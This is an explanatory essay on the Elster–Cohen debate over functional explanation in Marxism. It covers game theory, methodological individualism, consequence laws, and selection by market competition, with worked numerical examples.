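Elster proposed that Marxists use this kind of reasoning wherever they had explained things by the needs of capital. The central idea of game theory is the equilibrium, a set of choices in which each player's choice is the best reply to the others'. In the table above, it is an equilibrium for both firms to pay low wages, but not for both to pay high wages.

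The same tools can show when capitalists will manage to act together. Suppose the two firms have a nine-in-ten chance of facing each other again after each year. Each pays high wages until the other cheats, and low wages ever after. They can expect to meet for ten years, so a firm that keeps paying high wages expects to earn 30. A firm that cheats at once earns 4 in the first year and 2 in each of the nine further years it can expect, for a total of 22. Cheating pays only when the chance of another year is below one half. The threat of low wages can therefore keep two firms cooperating. Among a thousand firms, one that cuts wages is harder to spot, and the others cannot punish it without also hurting those that kept wages high. If this is right, employers' collective action should be more common in industries with a few long-established firms, which a historian could check.

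Elster applied the method to workers too. A worker gains from a union's victories whether or not he joins, so each has a reason to leave the strike to the others. Repetition may solve this problem for workers, as it can for firms. Alternatively, people who work side by side may come to care about one another, so that each wants to join as long as the others do. Elster thought the second account more realistic for the early labour movement. To model the modern state, he recommended a game between it, workers and employers. Workers limit their wage demands only if they expect employers to invest the profits, and employers invest only if they expect workers not to take all the gains later. The state, which has its own aims, can influence both expectations by taxing profits and giving tax relief on investment.

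Elster admitted that game theory has limits. Some games have no equilibrium that the players can find by reasoning alone, and others have several. Game theorists usually take people's preferences as given, whereas Marxists want to know where the preferences came from. The theory also assumes that all the players are equally rational, which leaves little room for bluff and manipulation.

One of Elster's own examples shows these limits. Some Marxists say that when wages rise, inventors turn to labour-saving machines because this serves capital by reducing demand for labour and bringing wages down again. Elster replied that "capital is not a collective actor with eyes that see and hands that move". But he could not replace the explanation with a simple account of individual firms. When wages rise, a firm will first use more machinery of the kinds it already knows. After that, as the economist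 W. E. G. Salter pointed out, a pound saved on coal is worth as much as a pound saved on wages, so the firm has no special reason to look for inventions that save labour.

A firm would have a reason to look for labour-saving inventions if it expected wages to go on rising. But if every firm expected this and looked for them, demand for labour would fall and wages would stop rising. A firm gains by looking only if the others don't. Game theory gives no answer here, and Elster turned to ordinary causes. The economist Paul David had suggested that more expensive labour pushes firms towards methods that use more machinery, and that technical progress happens to be faster in those methods. Or managers may focus on whichever cost has just gone up. So it can be right to demand microfoundations even where game theory doesn't help.

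Cohen answered the proposal in Theory and Society (1982). He accepted that game theory could help explain strikes, alliances between classes and the course of revolutions, but denied that it could be central to Marxism. He thought Marxism was fundamentally more about the productive forces and relations of production that constrain people's behaviour than about the behaviour itself. A game theorist starts with the players, their options and their rewards. In the wage game, two firms own the machinery, and the workers own none and have to work for one of them. Cohen asked why a society has that structure at all. He answered that the structure suits the development of the productive forces at that stage, and that in the long run what suits their development also decides which class wins.

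Cohen was right about what a game theorist usually takes for granted. Roemer's model goes a step further back. In it, people start with unequal property and become employers or workers by making the best choice open to them. But the model takes the unequal property as given, so whether game theory is marginal depends on what made property unequal. The historian Robert Brenner, another contributor to Roemer's collection, argued nearly the opposite of Cohen's thesis. He held that property relations must change before the productive forces can develop, and that how they change is decided by the outcome of class struggles, which depends on the balance of strength in each place. If Brenner is right, the struggles that Cohen considered secondary settle the economic structure, and a theory of conflict belongs near the centre of Marxism.

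Neither side in this exchange defended treating capital as an agent. Roemer observed that Elster and Cohen both based historical change on the rational behaviour of individuals. Elster's objection to describing a goal that no one holds therefore applies to Marx's looser phrases and to many of his followers, but not to Cohen.

### Whether facts about individuals can replace social facts

Levine, Sober and Wright instead attacked methodological individualism, the doctrine behind the charge. They took it to be the reductionist claim that an explanation in terms of classes, firms or markets should in principle give way to one that mentions only individuals and their properties. They accepted that every particular social event consists of what particular people do, but denied that the same holds for kinds of event.

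They compared social facts with fitness in biology. Giraffes may be fit because of their long necks and frogs because of their sticky tongues. Biologists explain a great deal by fitness, even though no single bodily feature is what fitness consists of in every species. Many social facts are more like fitness than like water, which is always H₂O. One example is the claim that mills with higher costs than their rivals tend to fail. In one mill the manager drinks, in another the spindles are forty years old, and in a third the coal has to come by cart. One can explain each failure through individuals, but no description of individuals covers all three and also leaves out the mills that prospered. Replacing the general claim with a list of such explanations would lose what the failures had in common.

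The argument defeats reduction but not the demand for microfoundations, which Levine, Sober and Wright endorsed. We can trust the claim about mills because we know why such different histories end in the same way. Customers and creditors react to a mill's prices and debts, whatever caused them. Nobody has described anything that would bring such different governments to the same result, so it is reasonable to ask for an account in terms of individuals when someone claims that states serve capital. The argument also doesn't show that capital has purposes. Something can help explain an outcome without having purposes, as a frog's fitness helps explain why there are frogs.

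In *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, Schwartz (1993) responded to Elster's claim that functional explanation commits Marxists to strange collective subjects. He argued that the claim depends on an implausible version of methodological individualism, which amounts to eliminativism about social phenomena, the view that they do not exist. That is much stronger than saying that they consist of something else, because a choir, for example, consists of singers and still exists.

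Elster could not consistently have meant his remark that capital is only shorthand for capitalists as eliminativism, because he wrote of trade unions and firms as "collective actors" and allowed the state goals of its own. He needed only the milder claim that capital consists of people and their dealings and has no mind. That claim rules out "capital wants a longer day" as a literal statement, but it doesn't rule out functional explanation, because a thing can benefit from a practice without having a mind. Schwartz therefore seems right that the two objections are separate. A Marxist who says that unemployment persists because it benefits employers must still identify a feedback loop to answer Elster, but has not committed himself to a collective mind.

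Mandel objected from another direction, arguing that people have many conflicting motives and that social conditions decide which of them matter. An employer may believe in higher wages, public health or the salvation of his workers' souls. But as long as rivals can undercut him, he has to treat wages first of all as a cost to be cut if he wants to avoid bankruptcy. Knowing whether a mill owner is kind or greedy therefore doesn't help much in predicting what he pays. Mandel added that the pressure to cut wages varies. In prosperous periods, large firms can see their own workers as customers, as Henry Ford did, while small firms follow more slowly because they fear losing market share.

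Mandel used the same kind of argument against Elster's praise for Max Weber, who had investigated where early capitalists got their urge to reinvest their profits. Mandel replied that merchants had reinvested for thousands of years, but rulers could confiscate any fortune that grew too visible, so the merchants hid part of their wealth or bought land with it. Their motives stayed the same, but they became more secure. The French crown could still ruin the banker Jacques Coeur in the fifteenth century, but a century later Charles V could not do the same to the Antwerp and German bankers who paid for his wars.

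These are good explanations, and an individualist can accept them. Mandel presented them as evidence that individuals do not explain social facts, because he thought Elster abstracted individuals from their circumstances. But methodological individualists allow relations between people into their explanations, including the relation between a merchant and a king who may rob him. Mandel's employer, who has to cut wages whatever he thinks of his workers, is in the position of firm A in the wage table. His rivals' choices leave him one sensible course, and we need only assume that he wants to stay in business. Mandel's objection still holds as a point about emphasis, since a historian learns more from prices and property law than from employers' letters and diaries where competition is fierce.

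Mandel agreed with Elster that capital is not an agent, and denied that it has a logic "separate and apart from the sum-total of human beings" involved. Yet a few pages later he wrote that capital was cutting its workers' wages in all the advanced countries, and asked whether it had "suddenly gone mad". Given his earlier denial, he can only have meant that many employers, under the same pressure on their profits, were making the same choice.

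## Cohen's defence of functional explanation without a known mechanism

Cohen did not credit capital with a mind, so Elster's objection to purposes without a subject does not apply to his theory of history. Elster's objection that functional explanations lack a mechanism does apply, because Cohen admitted that he had no good account of how benefiting production sustains an economic structure, or how benefiting that structure sustains a legal system. He still thought his explanations could be true, and that historians could have evidence for them before anyone had found the mechanism.

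### Why Marx's theory needs functional explanation

Cohen (2010), in *Forças produtivas e relações de produção*, the Portuguese version of an essay from 1983, drew four claims from Marx:

1. The level of the productive forces explains the economic structure.
2. The economic structure explains the superstructure.
3. The economic structure promotes the growth of the productive forces.
4. The superstructure stabilises the economic structure.

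Read as ordinary causal claims, these seem circular, since an owner has economic power over his factory only because the law protects that power. Cohen replied by distinguishing the single owner from the whole structure. A particular owner has power over his factory because the law gives him a right to it, but the law contains such rights because they sustain an economy in which people like him control factories.

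Cohen wrote that he knew no way except functional explanation to make the four claims consistent. Another way is to let causes alternate over time. Steam engines made large mills worthwhile, the mills created a market for better engines, and better engines made still larger mills worthwhile. But this account puts the productive forces and the economic structure on an equal footing, whereas Marx gave the forces priority. A Marxist who will settle for mutual influence can therefore do without functional explanation.

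Functional explanation does not secure that priority by itself, as the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs pointed out to Cohen. Even if the economic structure that would best promote production always prevails, which structure that is might depend on what people believe. Wage labour might work best among people who think that hard work pleases God, and serfdom among people who think that God appointed their lords. Religion would then determine the economic structure. Cohen accepted the point and said that his theory needed a further premise, that the level of productive power determines which structure would promote its growth. He measured that level by how little labour it takes to meet the producers' unavoidable physical needs.

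Cohen also allowed for periods of transition. When a structure stops helping production, the class it empowers will hang on to it for as long as possible. During such a period, he said, the structure exists because it suited the productive forces until recently.

### From an effect to a law

Functional explanation seems to make a later event responsible for an earlier one. Cohen's example was shoemaking, where factories operate on a large scale because large-scale production is cheaper. Suppose that a factory moves into a bigger building in 1890 and its costs fall in 1891. If someone says that the factory grew because its costs fell, they are using an event of 1891 to explain an event of 1890. Saying that it grew because growing lowered its costs has the same fault, since growing could not lower the costs until the factory had grown.

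Cohen answered that the factory grew because the situation was such that growing would lower its costs. This was already true in 1889, when the firm was still in its old building, and it depended on the machines then on sale, the price of coal and the number of customers within reach. Such a fact is a disposition, like the solubility of a sugar lump, which the lump has before anyone drops it into tea. The explaining fact comes before the growth, as a cause should, and it would have been true even if the owner had died and the factory had never moved.

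One such fact explains little unless facts of that kind generally have the same result. So Cohen needed a consequence law, of the form "whenever A would bring about B, A comes about". With the law in place, the explanation becomes a short deduction:

- Whenever larger plants would lower costs in an industry, the plants in that industry grow.
- Larger plants would lower costs in the shoe industry.
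- Therefore the plants in the shoe industry grow.

Cohen's form of explanation follows a pattern that the philosopher Carl Hempel had made standard, in which one explains an event by deducing it from a law and the circumstances. Its only unusual feature is that the law has one "if" inside another. Rendueles (2006), in *Explicación funcional y sociología popular*, wrote the law as (E→F)→E, where E is the practice and F is its effect.

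The arrow inside the brackets has to mean "would cause". In elementary logic, "if E then F" means only that E does not occur without F, so it is true whenever E does not occur. "If the plants grow, costs fall" would then be true of any industry whose plants never grew, and the law would require those plants to grow. The law could therefore hold only if plants grew in every industry. If the arrow means "would cause", the inner statement can be false of an industry with small plants. For example, two hundred violin makers under one roof might make violins no more cheaply than two, in which case the law does not predict that violin workshops will grow.

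Cohen did not treat "x has the function of doing y" as an explanation in itself. The philosopher Larry Wright had argued that it is one, because "What is the function of the heart?" and "Why do we have hearts?" often receive the same answer. Cohen (1986), in *La teoría de la historia de Karl Marx*, the Spanish edition of his 1978 book, replied that "What came before the fire?" and "Why did the fire start?" often receive the same answer too, but nobody concludes that whatever comes before an event explains it. He thought Wright had shown only that people sometimes offer statements about functions as explanations.

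The consequence law gives a way to tell when someone is entitled to offer a functional explanation without knowing the mechanism. *Discussion Issues on Functional Explanations*, a list of points for debate that uses Cohen's shoe factory example, includes the claim that the earth is 93 million miles from the sun because mammals need it to be. Mammals may well need something close to that distance. But planets do not in general end up at distances where mammals could live, as Venus and Mars show, so no consequence law supports the claim. Cohen could reject it without asking about a mechanism.

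Rendueles doubted that such dispositions can support functional explanations. His main example was the Hopi rain dance, which sociologists have often explained by the way it holds the community together. On Cohen's account, the Hopi perform the dance because their society is such that a dance would increase its cohesion. Calling a dry lump of sugar soluble means that it has the same inner structure as the lumps that have dissolved. Chemists can describe that structure, but nobody can describe the feature of a society that would make a dance unite it. Rendueles concluded that Cohen was wrong to treat statements like the one about the dance as early versions of scientific laws.

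The comparison with sugar partly favours Cohen, because cooks had seen enough sugar dissolve to know that it was soluble long before anyone had a theory of molecules. There is little similar evidence about the rain dance, because few people have compared societies that a dance would unite with societies that it would not.

*Two Qualms about Functionalist Marxism* (1990) went further, arguing that no explanation can fit Cohen's model and that, even if one could, it would not help to bring out the causal core of Marx's theory. The second objection is more awkward for a Marxist, because a formula that applies equally to birds, shoe factories and rain dances leaves out what was specific to Marx's account of how steam power and factories were connected.

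### Explaining before anyone knows the mechanism

Cohen separated the question of why something happens from the question of how. A child can correctly explain that a match lit because somebody struck it, without knowing anything about friction or oxygen. Cohen called supplying the mechanism "elaborating" the explanation. He thought a naturalist could likewise say correctly that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly, without knowing how the usefulness of the bones led to their existence. Lamarck gave a bad account of how this happened early in the nineteenth century, and Darwin later gave a good one. If only explanations with a known mechanism were acceptable, nobody before Darwin should have said that birds have hollow bones because of flight, but Cohen thought a naturalist would have been right to say it.

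The example supports Cohen less than it seems to. Many naturalists before Darwin did have a mechanism in mind, since they thought God had designed the bird. They were explaining the bones by an intention, a kind of explanation Elster would have accepted if he had believed in the designer. So the history of biology shows only that people could be right about why the bones were hollow while being wrong about how they came to be so. It does not show that people explained traits by their usefulness while leaving the mechanism open.

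They were not entirely right about why, either. Some dinosaurs that never flew had hollow bones, so flight cannot explain why hollow bones first appeared, though it may explain why birds kept them. Someone who knows only that a trait is useful can easily confuse the two explanations.

Cohen did not think that a feature's usefulness was enough evidence for a functional explanation. To support one, he wrote, "we look for appropriately consonant and discrepant parallel instances" (*Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* quotes this from his 1982 reply to Elster). A naturalist could compare flying birds with penguins, whose bones are mostly solid. A historian could study two hundred industries. Suppose larger plants would have been cheaper to run in a hundred of them, and plants grew in 74 of these. In the other hundred, larger plants would have been no cheaper, and plants grew in only 26. This would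 support a law about what usually happens, though not one that holds without exception. Cohen thought such evidence can justify saying that plants grow because larger ones are cheaper, even if the historian does not know whether the owners worked this out or rivals drove the small plants out of business.

Most Marxist claims of the kind Elster attacked fail this standard. One example is the claim that unemployment persists because it holds wages down. The corresponding consequence law is that unemployment comes about whenever it would hold wages down. In Britain, unemployment stayed at around 2 per cent for most of the 1950s, although more of it would presumably have restrained wages, so the law is false as it stands. A Marxist could reply that unemployment returned in the 1970s and 1980s, but would then have to say in advance how long the delay may be.

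Like Elster, Cohen complained that other Marxists rarely say what would count against the claim that the state serves capitalism, and that they take a policy's benefit to capitalism as the reason for the policy. He wrote that welfare programmes and legal protection for trade unions might serve capitalism indirectly, but that this needs careful argument.

### Four ways to fill in the mechanism

Cohen accepted that every true functional explanation has a mechanism behind it, and in his book described four kinds. He thought two of them, alone or combined, would be enough for factories.

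The first is purposive. The owners know that a larger plant would be cheaper to run, and they build one for that reason. Elster would call this an intentional explanation. For Cohen it remains functional, because the fact that larger plants would be cheaper still explains why they exist, through the owners' knowledge of it. The disagreement is partly over a word, but it affects the evidence for functional explanation, since Elster had already classed as intentional many cases that Cohen could cite in its favour.

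In a Darwinian elaboration, nobody needs to know that size lowers costs. Some owners build large plants out of vanity or by accident, and the smaller plants close because their costs are higher. A Lamarckian elaboration falls between these two. Lamarck believed that animals change their organs by using them and pass the change on to their young, so a giraffe that stretches for high leaves will have offspring with slightly longer necks. A social practice could change similarly if people adjusted it a little at a time as they used it, and newcomers learned the adjusted version. For example, workers in a cramped shop might keep moving benches out of one another's way until the shop had an efficient layout that nobody had planned.

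In the last kind of elaboration, the self-deceptive, the benefit of a practice or belief influences people without their admitting it to themselves. A mill owner who profits from a twelve-hour day may come to believe sincerely that shorter hours would send his workers to the gin shop. The belief spares him a bad conscience, which helps to explain why he holds it, though he would deny this. The elaboration works only when the benefit goes to the person who holds the belief, so it does not explain why the workers should believe the same thing.

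All four are possible, but Cohen had difficulty saying which of them operates in Marx's theory. He relied most on the purposive one, arguing that people are rational enough to want to escape toil, so in the long run they will adopt the arrangements that let them produce more. In *Can Marxism be rescued?*, a 1987 review of Elster and the other Analytical Marxists, Alan Ryan objected that Marx thought capitalism forced this kind of calculation on people, so the calculation could not explain why capitalism arose. He added that if the ancient Greeks cared more for politics than for profit, as Marx supposed, they would have put little effort into improving production.

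According to Wolff, Levine and Wright raised the problem of collective action, which Elster had illustrated with employers and the wages they pay. In Levine and Wright's case, each serf has a reason to leave the dangerous work of overthrowing the old economic structure to others. Cohen and the philosopher Will Kymlicka wrote a detailed rebuttal.

### A third factor, and a cause that gets there first

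Elster argued that a consequence law can hold even though the disposition does not explain the practice. This can happen when a third factor produces both. Suppose some of the two hundred industries are in towns with a railway. The railway brings cheap coal, which makes large steam-driven plants cheaper to run than small ones. It also brings new customers, and owners hire more workers to serve them whether or not this lowers the cost of each item. The table uses invented figures to show how many industries had growing plants.

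| | Larger plants would be cheaper | Larger plants would not be cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| **Towns with a railway** | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| **Towns without a railway** | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| **All towns** | 74 of 100 (74%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |

The bottom row contains the figures that seemed to support Cohen's law. The rows above it show that plants grew in nine out of ten industries with a railway and in one out of ten without one, whether or not larger plants were cheaper. A historian who had only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that plants grew because larger ones were cheaper.

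Elster's second possibility is pre-emption, where the disposition would have produced the practice but another cause produces it first. Suppose that large shoe factories are cheaper to run, and that competition would have closed the small ones within ten years. In the second year the army orders half a million pairs of boots and will deal only with firms that can make them all under one roof, so the small firms merge and build large factories. The consequence law could hold without exception, and it would still be false to explain these factories by their lower costs, because the firms built them to fill the army's order. Pre-emption is a more serious problem for Cohen than a third factor. Looking at more cases would expose a third factor such as the railway, but it would not reveal pre-emption if in every case some other cause acted before competition did.

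Cohen could answer that neither problem is unique to functional explanation. Doctors also have to worry about third factors when they find that people who carry matches are more likely to get lung cancer, and a man with a fatal disease may die in a car crash before the disease kills him. Nobody concludes from this that causes explain nothing until we know the mechanism. Researchers compare smokers who carry matches with smokers who don't. Cohen's "parallel instances" allow the same kind of comparison, because a historian who suspects the railway can compare industries within the same kind of town, as in the upper rows of the table.

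This reply works well for third factors that someone has thought of. Elizabeth Holzer, a student in Wright's seminar, asked whether researchers who set out to find matching instances would be likely to notice the ones that don't match, and Cohen offered no rule that would make them do so. His comparisons are weaker against pre-emption, because the natural way to discover the army's order is to find out what led to the building of the factories, which is already a search for the mechanism.

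Rendueles reports that Elster's practical worry was that consequence laws would give social scientists an excuse not to look for mechanisms. Elster came to accept that Cohen's laws were formally in order, but he treated explanations based on them as second best.

### Why the claims are hard to test

Cohen's comparison with ordinary causes depends on the assumption that a functional explanation can be tested like any other causal claim. *Mechanisms and Functional Hypotheses in Social Science* disputes this, arguing that functional explanations are connected with second-order causal claims. An ordinary causal claim is that larger plants lower costs. The second-order claim is that the fact that larger plants lower costs causes plants to grow.

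The better a consequence law fits the facts, the harder it can be to check the disposition on which the explanation depends. To learn whether larger plants lower costs in the shoe industry, for example, a historian compares the accounts of large plants with those of small ones. But if the law is true, plants have grown in every industry where larger ones would lower costs, and there may be no small ones left to compare. Where larger plants would not lower costs, all the plants may have stayed small, so nobody can see what a large one would have cost.

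For shoes, one can get round this by looking at the years when some firms had grown and others had not, or by asking engineers for estimates. The problem is much harder to get round for Marx's theory. To know that capitalism would develop production better than feudalism in a given century, one needs to see both at work with the same tools and the same population. But countries with different economic structures usually differ in many other ways, and they copy and conquer one another, so they are not independent cases. Marx also had only a handful of economic structures to compare, whereas a naturalist in 1800 had thousands of species.

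Knowing the mechanism helps because it breaks the second-order claim into ordinary ones. If competition made the factories grow, then small firms should have had higher costs, firms with higher costs should have gone bankrupt more often, and their customers should have moved to larger rivals. A historian can check each of these separately, and if the army's order came first, she will probably find it in the process.

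The article therefore agrees with Elster that mechanisms are valuable, but it denies that this supports methodological individualism, because the mechanism need not consist of interactions between individuals. For example, the check on the shoe factories uses only facts about firms, such as their costs and bankruptcies, and the historian never has to learn what any owner thought.

### What Cohen conceded

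In his 1982 reply to Elster, Cohen granted that Marxists had not yet produced good elaborations of their functional explanations. In the 1983 essay he said the same of his own book, calling its answers not very satisfactory. He thought it was not enough to say that class struggle adjusts the economic structure to the productive forces. He also wanted to know what rouses the new class to fight and what guarantees that it wins. But he still held that a functional explanation can be sound without such answers. In the same essay he called functional explanation a valid method and wrote that historical materialism, his name for Marx's theory, could not avoid it.

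Cohen also revised some details. In 1978 he had treated functional explanations as explanations by consequence and cited natural selection in their support. By 1982 he distinguished the two kinds of explanation and questioned whether evolutionary biology supports the functional kind. One reason for doubt is that natural selection can only preserve variations that happen to occur, so traits do not always appear when they would be useful. Bats, for example, would perhaps fly better with air-filled bones like those of birds, but theirs contain marrow.

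Cohen made a larger concession about when an economic structure starts to hold production back. The philosopher Richard Miller had noticed that Cohen's book wavered between two accounts. On the first, which Cohen called Absolute Stagnation, the structure stops all further growth in productivity. On the second, Relative Inferiority, production may still be growing, but it would grow faster under a different structure. Marx predicted that every class structure would eventually hold production back and that revolution would then follow. Cohen saw no good reason to think that capitalism would ever stop productivity from growing, so the first prediction looks false if holding production back means Absolute Stagnation. If it means Relative Inferiority, that prediction looks plausible but the prediction of revolution does not, because people in an economy growing by 2 per cent a year are unlikely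 to risk a civil war for a system that might grow by 3.

This matters for the consequence law, which compares structures. If people put up with the slower of two structures because changing it is dangerous, the structure that would best develop production does not always come about. Wolff also mentions historical evidence against the theory from the American philosopher Joshua Cohen, who pointed to long periods in which productive power declined, most notably after the fall of the Roman Empire.

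Ryan's review appeared while Cohen was still working through these difficulties. Ryan wrote that Cohen stood by his reading of Marx but "now agrees with Elster that such explanations are indefensible". He was right that Cohen stood by his reading, but the claim that Cohen agreed with Elster does not match what Cohen published. Cohen had defended explanation by consequences in print in 1982 and 1983. In *History, Labour, and Freedom* (1988), he again argued that historical materialism relies on functional explanation and set out a way to understand such explanations without letting effects explain their causes.

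Cohen's doubts were about the theory of history itself. He recalled writing the 1978 book partly out of gratitude to his parents and to the communist school he attended as a child, and only after finishing it did he feel free to disagree with Marx. According to Wolff, he came to think that he did not know how to tell whether the theory was true, more than that it was false. In 1988 he also argued that Marx had neglected people's need to identify with a nation or a religion, and he explored a more modest version of the theory, which claims only that religion and culture do not prevent the growth of production. A Marxist who holds that version no longer has to explain a church's existence by its effects on the economy.

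Rendueles thinks Elster and Cohen had by then reached something like a consensus, since Elster accepted the form of the law and Cohen accepted that there must be a mechanism. They still differed over what a historian may assert before finding the mechanism. If her comparisons were good enough, Cohen would let her say that the shoe factories grew because large ones were cheaper. Elster would want her to treat this as a suspicion and look for the bankruptcies. The difference matters for shoe factories, where she can make the comparisons. Cohen's theory of history had too few separate cases to compare, so it could not have met his own standard either.

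## Mechanisms that could make an effect explain its cause

A historian looking for the mechanism behind the shoe factories would have several possibilities to consider. Owners may have built large plants to cut costs. Competition may have ruined the owners who did not. Owners may have enlarged their plants for various reasons and kept them large once they saw the savings. Or the plants may have grown for reasons unconnected with cost, but if something had made them shrink, owners would have enlarged them again for the savings. These possibilities overlap with the elaborations that Cohen listed, but each would leave different evidence, and they don't all explain the same thing.

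### Deliberate design

Design requires a person or an organised group with an aim, a belief that some practice will serve it, and enough power to introduce the practice. For example, the directors of a railway might want punctual clerks, believe that schooling makes boys punctual, and pay for a school. A historian could learn from the directors' minutes why the school opened.

Van Parijs (1986), in *El marxismo funcionalista rehabilitado*, the Spanish version of his 1982 reply to Elster, observed that most functional claims in Marxist pamphlets and speeches make sense if read to mean that the ruling class set up the institution on purpose to serve its interests. He saw no methodological problem in such claims, which are true or false like any other claim about what people planned. Academic Marxists nevertheless tended to avoid them, and the French philosopher Louis Althusser dismissed them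 as explanations in terms of a clique.

Design explains a practice by the effect that somebody expected. The railway's school would have opened for the same reason even if its pupils had turned out to be always late, so its actual effect does not yet explain why it opened. *Functional explanation in economics* (Jackson, 2002) describes a resulting dilemma. If the purpose behind an institution belongs to people, functional explanation becomes a branch of intentional explanation, but if it belongs to nobody, the explanation attributes purposes to inanimate things.

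A practice can also last for reasons its designers never had. *How to Make a Functionalist Argument* (Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa, 2025) gives the example of the air-filled bicycle tyre. Its designers meant it to reduce vibration, but producers won over a different group of cyclists by presenting it as a way to go faster. The Young Men's Christian Association began with the aim of winning converts, slowly admitted people of every age and religion, and came to concentrate on exercise and social activities. The paper concludes that design mainly supplies new practices, and that another process determines which of them last.

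For claims about capital, the hardest condition to meet is that an organised group did the planning. A mill owner can plan for his own mill, and a cartel or a parliament can plan for many mills, as some historians think happened with the Factory Acts. Nobody has the job of planning for all the owners of capital everywhere. A Marxist who relies on design therefore has to name the body that did the planning and show that it could carry out its plan.

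### Competition between firms

Selection can make a practice more common in an economy without a planner. It requires that firms differ in the practice, that each firm keep to its own version for a long time, and that the practice be linked to the firm's growth or survival.

The American economist Armen Alchian made the classic case for market selection in 1950. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) begins with his statement that "realized profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success". He thought that firms that made profits survived and firms that made losses disappeared, whatever reasoning, if any, had led to those results. He compared this with a plant that grows towards the sunny side of a building without wanting the light, because the leaves that happen to get more of it grow faster. Alchian started from an extreme model in which firms act at random and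 without foresight, and argued that an economist could still predict what kind of firm would remain. He then added firms that imitate and experiment. In his comparison with biology, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profits to natural selection.

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed an evolutionary theory of firms in 1982. Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, cited them and Alchian for the idea that competition can explain how firms make decisions. Suppose one grocer reorders tea whenever the shelf is half empty, and another waits until a customer complains. The first sells more tea and opens new branches that follow the same rule. After a generation, most grocers may reorder early, although no one compared the two rules.

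Elster accepted functional explanation in cases like this, as the 1982 article shows. Pettit accepted it too, but thought it very implausible that similar competition lies behind the other practices sociologists explain by their functions, such as religious rituals.

Selection can work even if no one goes bankrupt and no owner changes his habits. Suppose that owners who reinvest their profits hold a tenth of all capital, and that their capital grows by 8 per cent a year. The other owners spend most of what they earn, and their capital grows by 2 per cent.

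| Year | Share of capital in reinvesting firms | Growth of all capital that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 16% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 26% | 3.6% |
| 30 | 38% | 4.3% |
| 40 | 52% | 5.1% |
| 50 | 66% | 6.0% |

For every £100 at the start, the reinvesting owners have £10, which grows at 8 per cent a year to £469 after 50 years. The others have £90, which grows at 2 per cent a year to £242. The reinvesting owners then hold £469 out of £711, or 66 per cent. Each owner still behaves as he did in the first year, but the keen ones own more, so an observer who saw only the right-hand column might wrongly conclude that the owners had become keener to expand. The calculation uses only growth rates, so the result would be the same if software took the firms' decisions.

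This meets Elster's demand for a feedback loop. Reinvestment makes a firm grow, which increases the share of capital held by firms that reinvest. The owners may reinvest out of piety, vanity or dislike of spending, and they don't need to know how common their habit has become. The loop explains why most capital is in firms that reinvest, but not why a particular owner reinvests or why anyone started to. As Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa put it, selection can explain why one variant spreads and another doesn't, but not where the variants came from.

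The result depends on the same practice staying profitable for decades. Suppose instead that the advantage reverses every five years. New machines make the old ones worthless, so the firms that bought the old ones grow by only 2 per cent a year, while the firms that kept their owners' money out of machinery grow by 8 per cent. The reinvesting firms' share rises from 10 per cent to about 13 per cent in the first five years, but it is back at 10 per cent after ten years and again after 50. If reinvestment is profitable in 30 of the 50 years and fails in 20, the share reaches only 16 per cent, which steady conditions would have produced in ten years.

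Elster raised a similar doubt in a footnote about a related process, in which institutions keep changing until nothing presses them to change further. He saw no reason to think that such adaptation would keep up with a changing social environment, as it does in biology. Van Parijs replied that societies may change faster than natural surroundings do, but people under pressure also look for something new, which animals can't do with their genes. He argued that any remaining difference would be one of degree, and could not justify allowing functional explanation in biology while banning it from social science. This is a fair answer to a ban, but someone who explains a particular practice by selection still has to show that the practice remained advantageous long enough to spread.

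The practice also has to last within each firm. Suppose that reinvestment always pays, but that each year a twentieth of the capital in reinvesting firms passes to heirs who prefer to spend. The reinvesting owners' £10 grows to £10.80, and 54 pence of that goes to the spenders. This leaves £10.26 out of a total of £102.60, so the reinvesting owners' share stays at 10 per cent for ever. Sidney Winter raised the general problem when he argued that Alchian had not explained how successful behaviour is preserved and copied. If profit comes by luck and nobody knows what produced it, other firms have nothing definite to imitate.

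Imitation is a further difficulty because people often copy a successful firm without knowing which of its habits made it successful. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa cite a simulation by David Strang and Michael Macy in which organisations that copied successful ones were especially prone to adopt worthless management fads. A practice can therefore spread through competition without benefiting the firms that adopt it. To show that it spread because it was profitable, a historian would have to find that it raised profits in otherwise similar firms.

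Van Parijs thought selection among social systems gave Elster his least troublesome functional explanations, but noticed that it breaks with methodological individualism. The table partly supports him, since it contains firms and growth rates but no beliefs or desires. Elster could answer that each growth rate summarises what an owner does with his profits and what his customers buy.

### Why competition doesn't select for capital as a whole

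In the table, reinvestment benefits both the firm that practises it and capital as a whole, whose growth rises from 2.6 to 6 per cent. The benefit to capital as a whole does not explain why reinvestment spread, because reinvestment would have spread without it.

Suppose that mills which work people to exhaustion grow 6 percentage points faster than mills that don't, the same advantage the reinvesting firms had. This time the practice also harms every mill, because worn-out workers are less useful to any mill that might hire them. For each 1 per cent of capital in the harsh mills, every mill's growth falls by 0.1 percentage points. Harsh mills start with 10 per cent of capital, and the other mills would grow by 2 per cent if no mill were harsh.

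After 50 years the harsh mills hold about 68 per cent of capital, slightly more than the reinvesting firms held. By then the damage lowers every mill's growth by 6.8 points, so the harsh mills grow by 1.2 per cent a year and the mild ones shrink by 4.8 per cent. Capital as a whole shrinks by about 0.7 per cent a year, whereas it would have grown by 2 per cent if every mill had been mild. Even the harsh mills grow more slowly than that. The practice spreads anyway because the damage slows all mills equally, whether or not they caused it, and only differences between firms affect their shares.

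Competition favours whatever makes a firm do better than its rivals, whether or not that is good for capital as a whole. It could select a practice for being good for capital as a whole only if there were many such wholes, some with the practice and some without, and the ones with it lasted longer or grew more. But all capital taken together has no rival. The same reasoning applies to Elster's employers, who each gain by paying low wages, whatever that does to their customers. An owner who paid high wages for the sake of capital would lose out to competitors.

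Some Marxists could reply that capital is divided by country. English owners compete with French ones, and a country that protects its workers' health may in the end outproduce one that doesn't. Capitalist economies have also competed with planned ones. Both kinds of competition may help explain what states do. But there are only a few dozen industrial countries, and they copy one another's laws. More importantly, a measure that helps English capital against French capital, such as a tariff, may harm capital as a whole. And if capitalism outlasted planning, that would help explain features that capitalist economies share and planned ones lacked, but not why some capitalist countries limited the working day before others did.

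### Keeping what works

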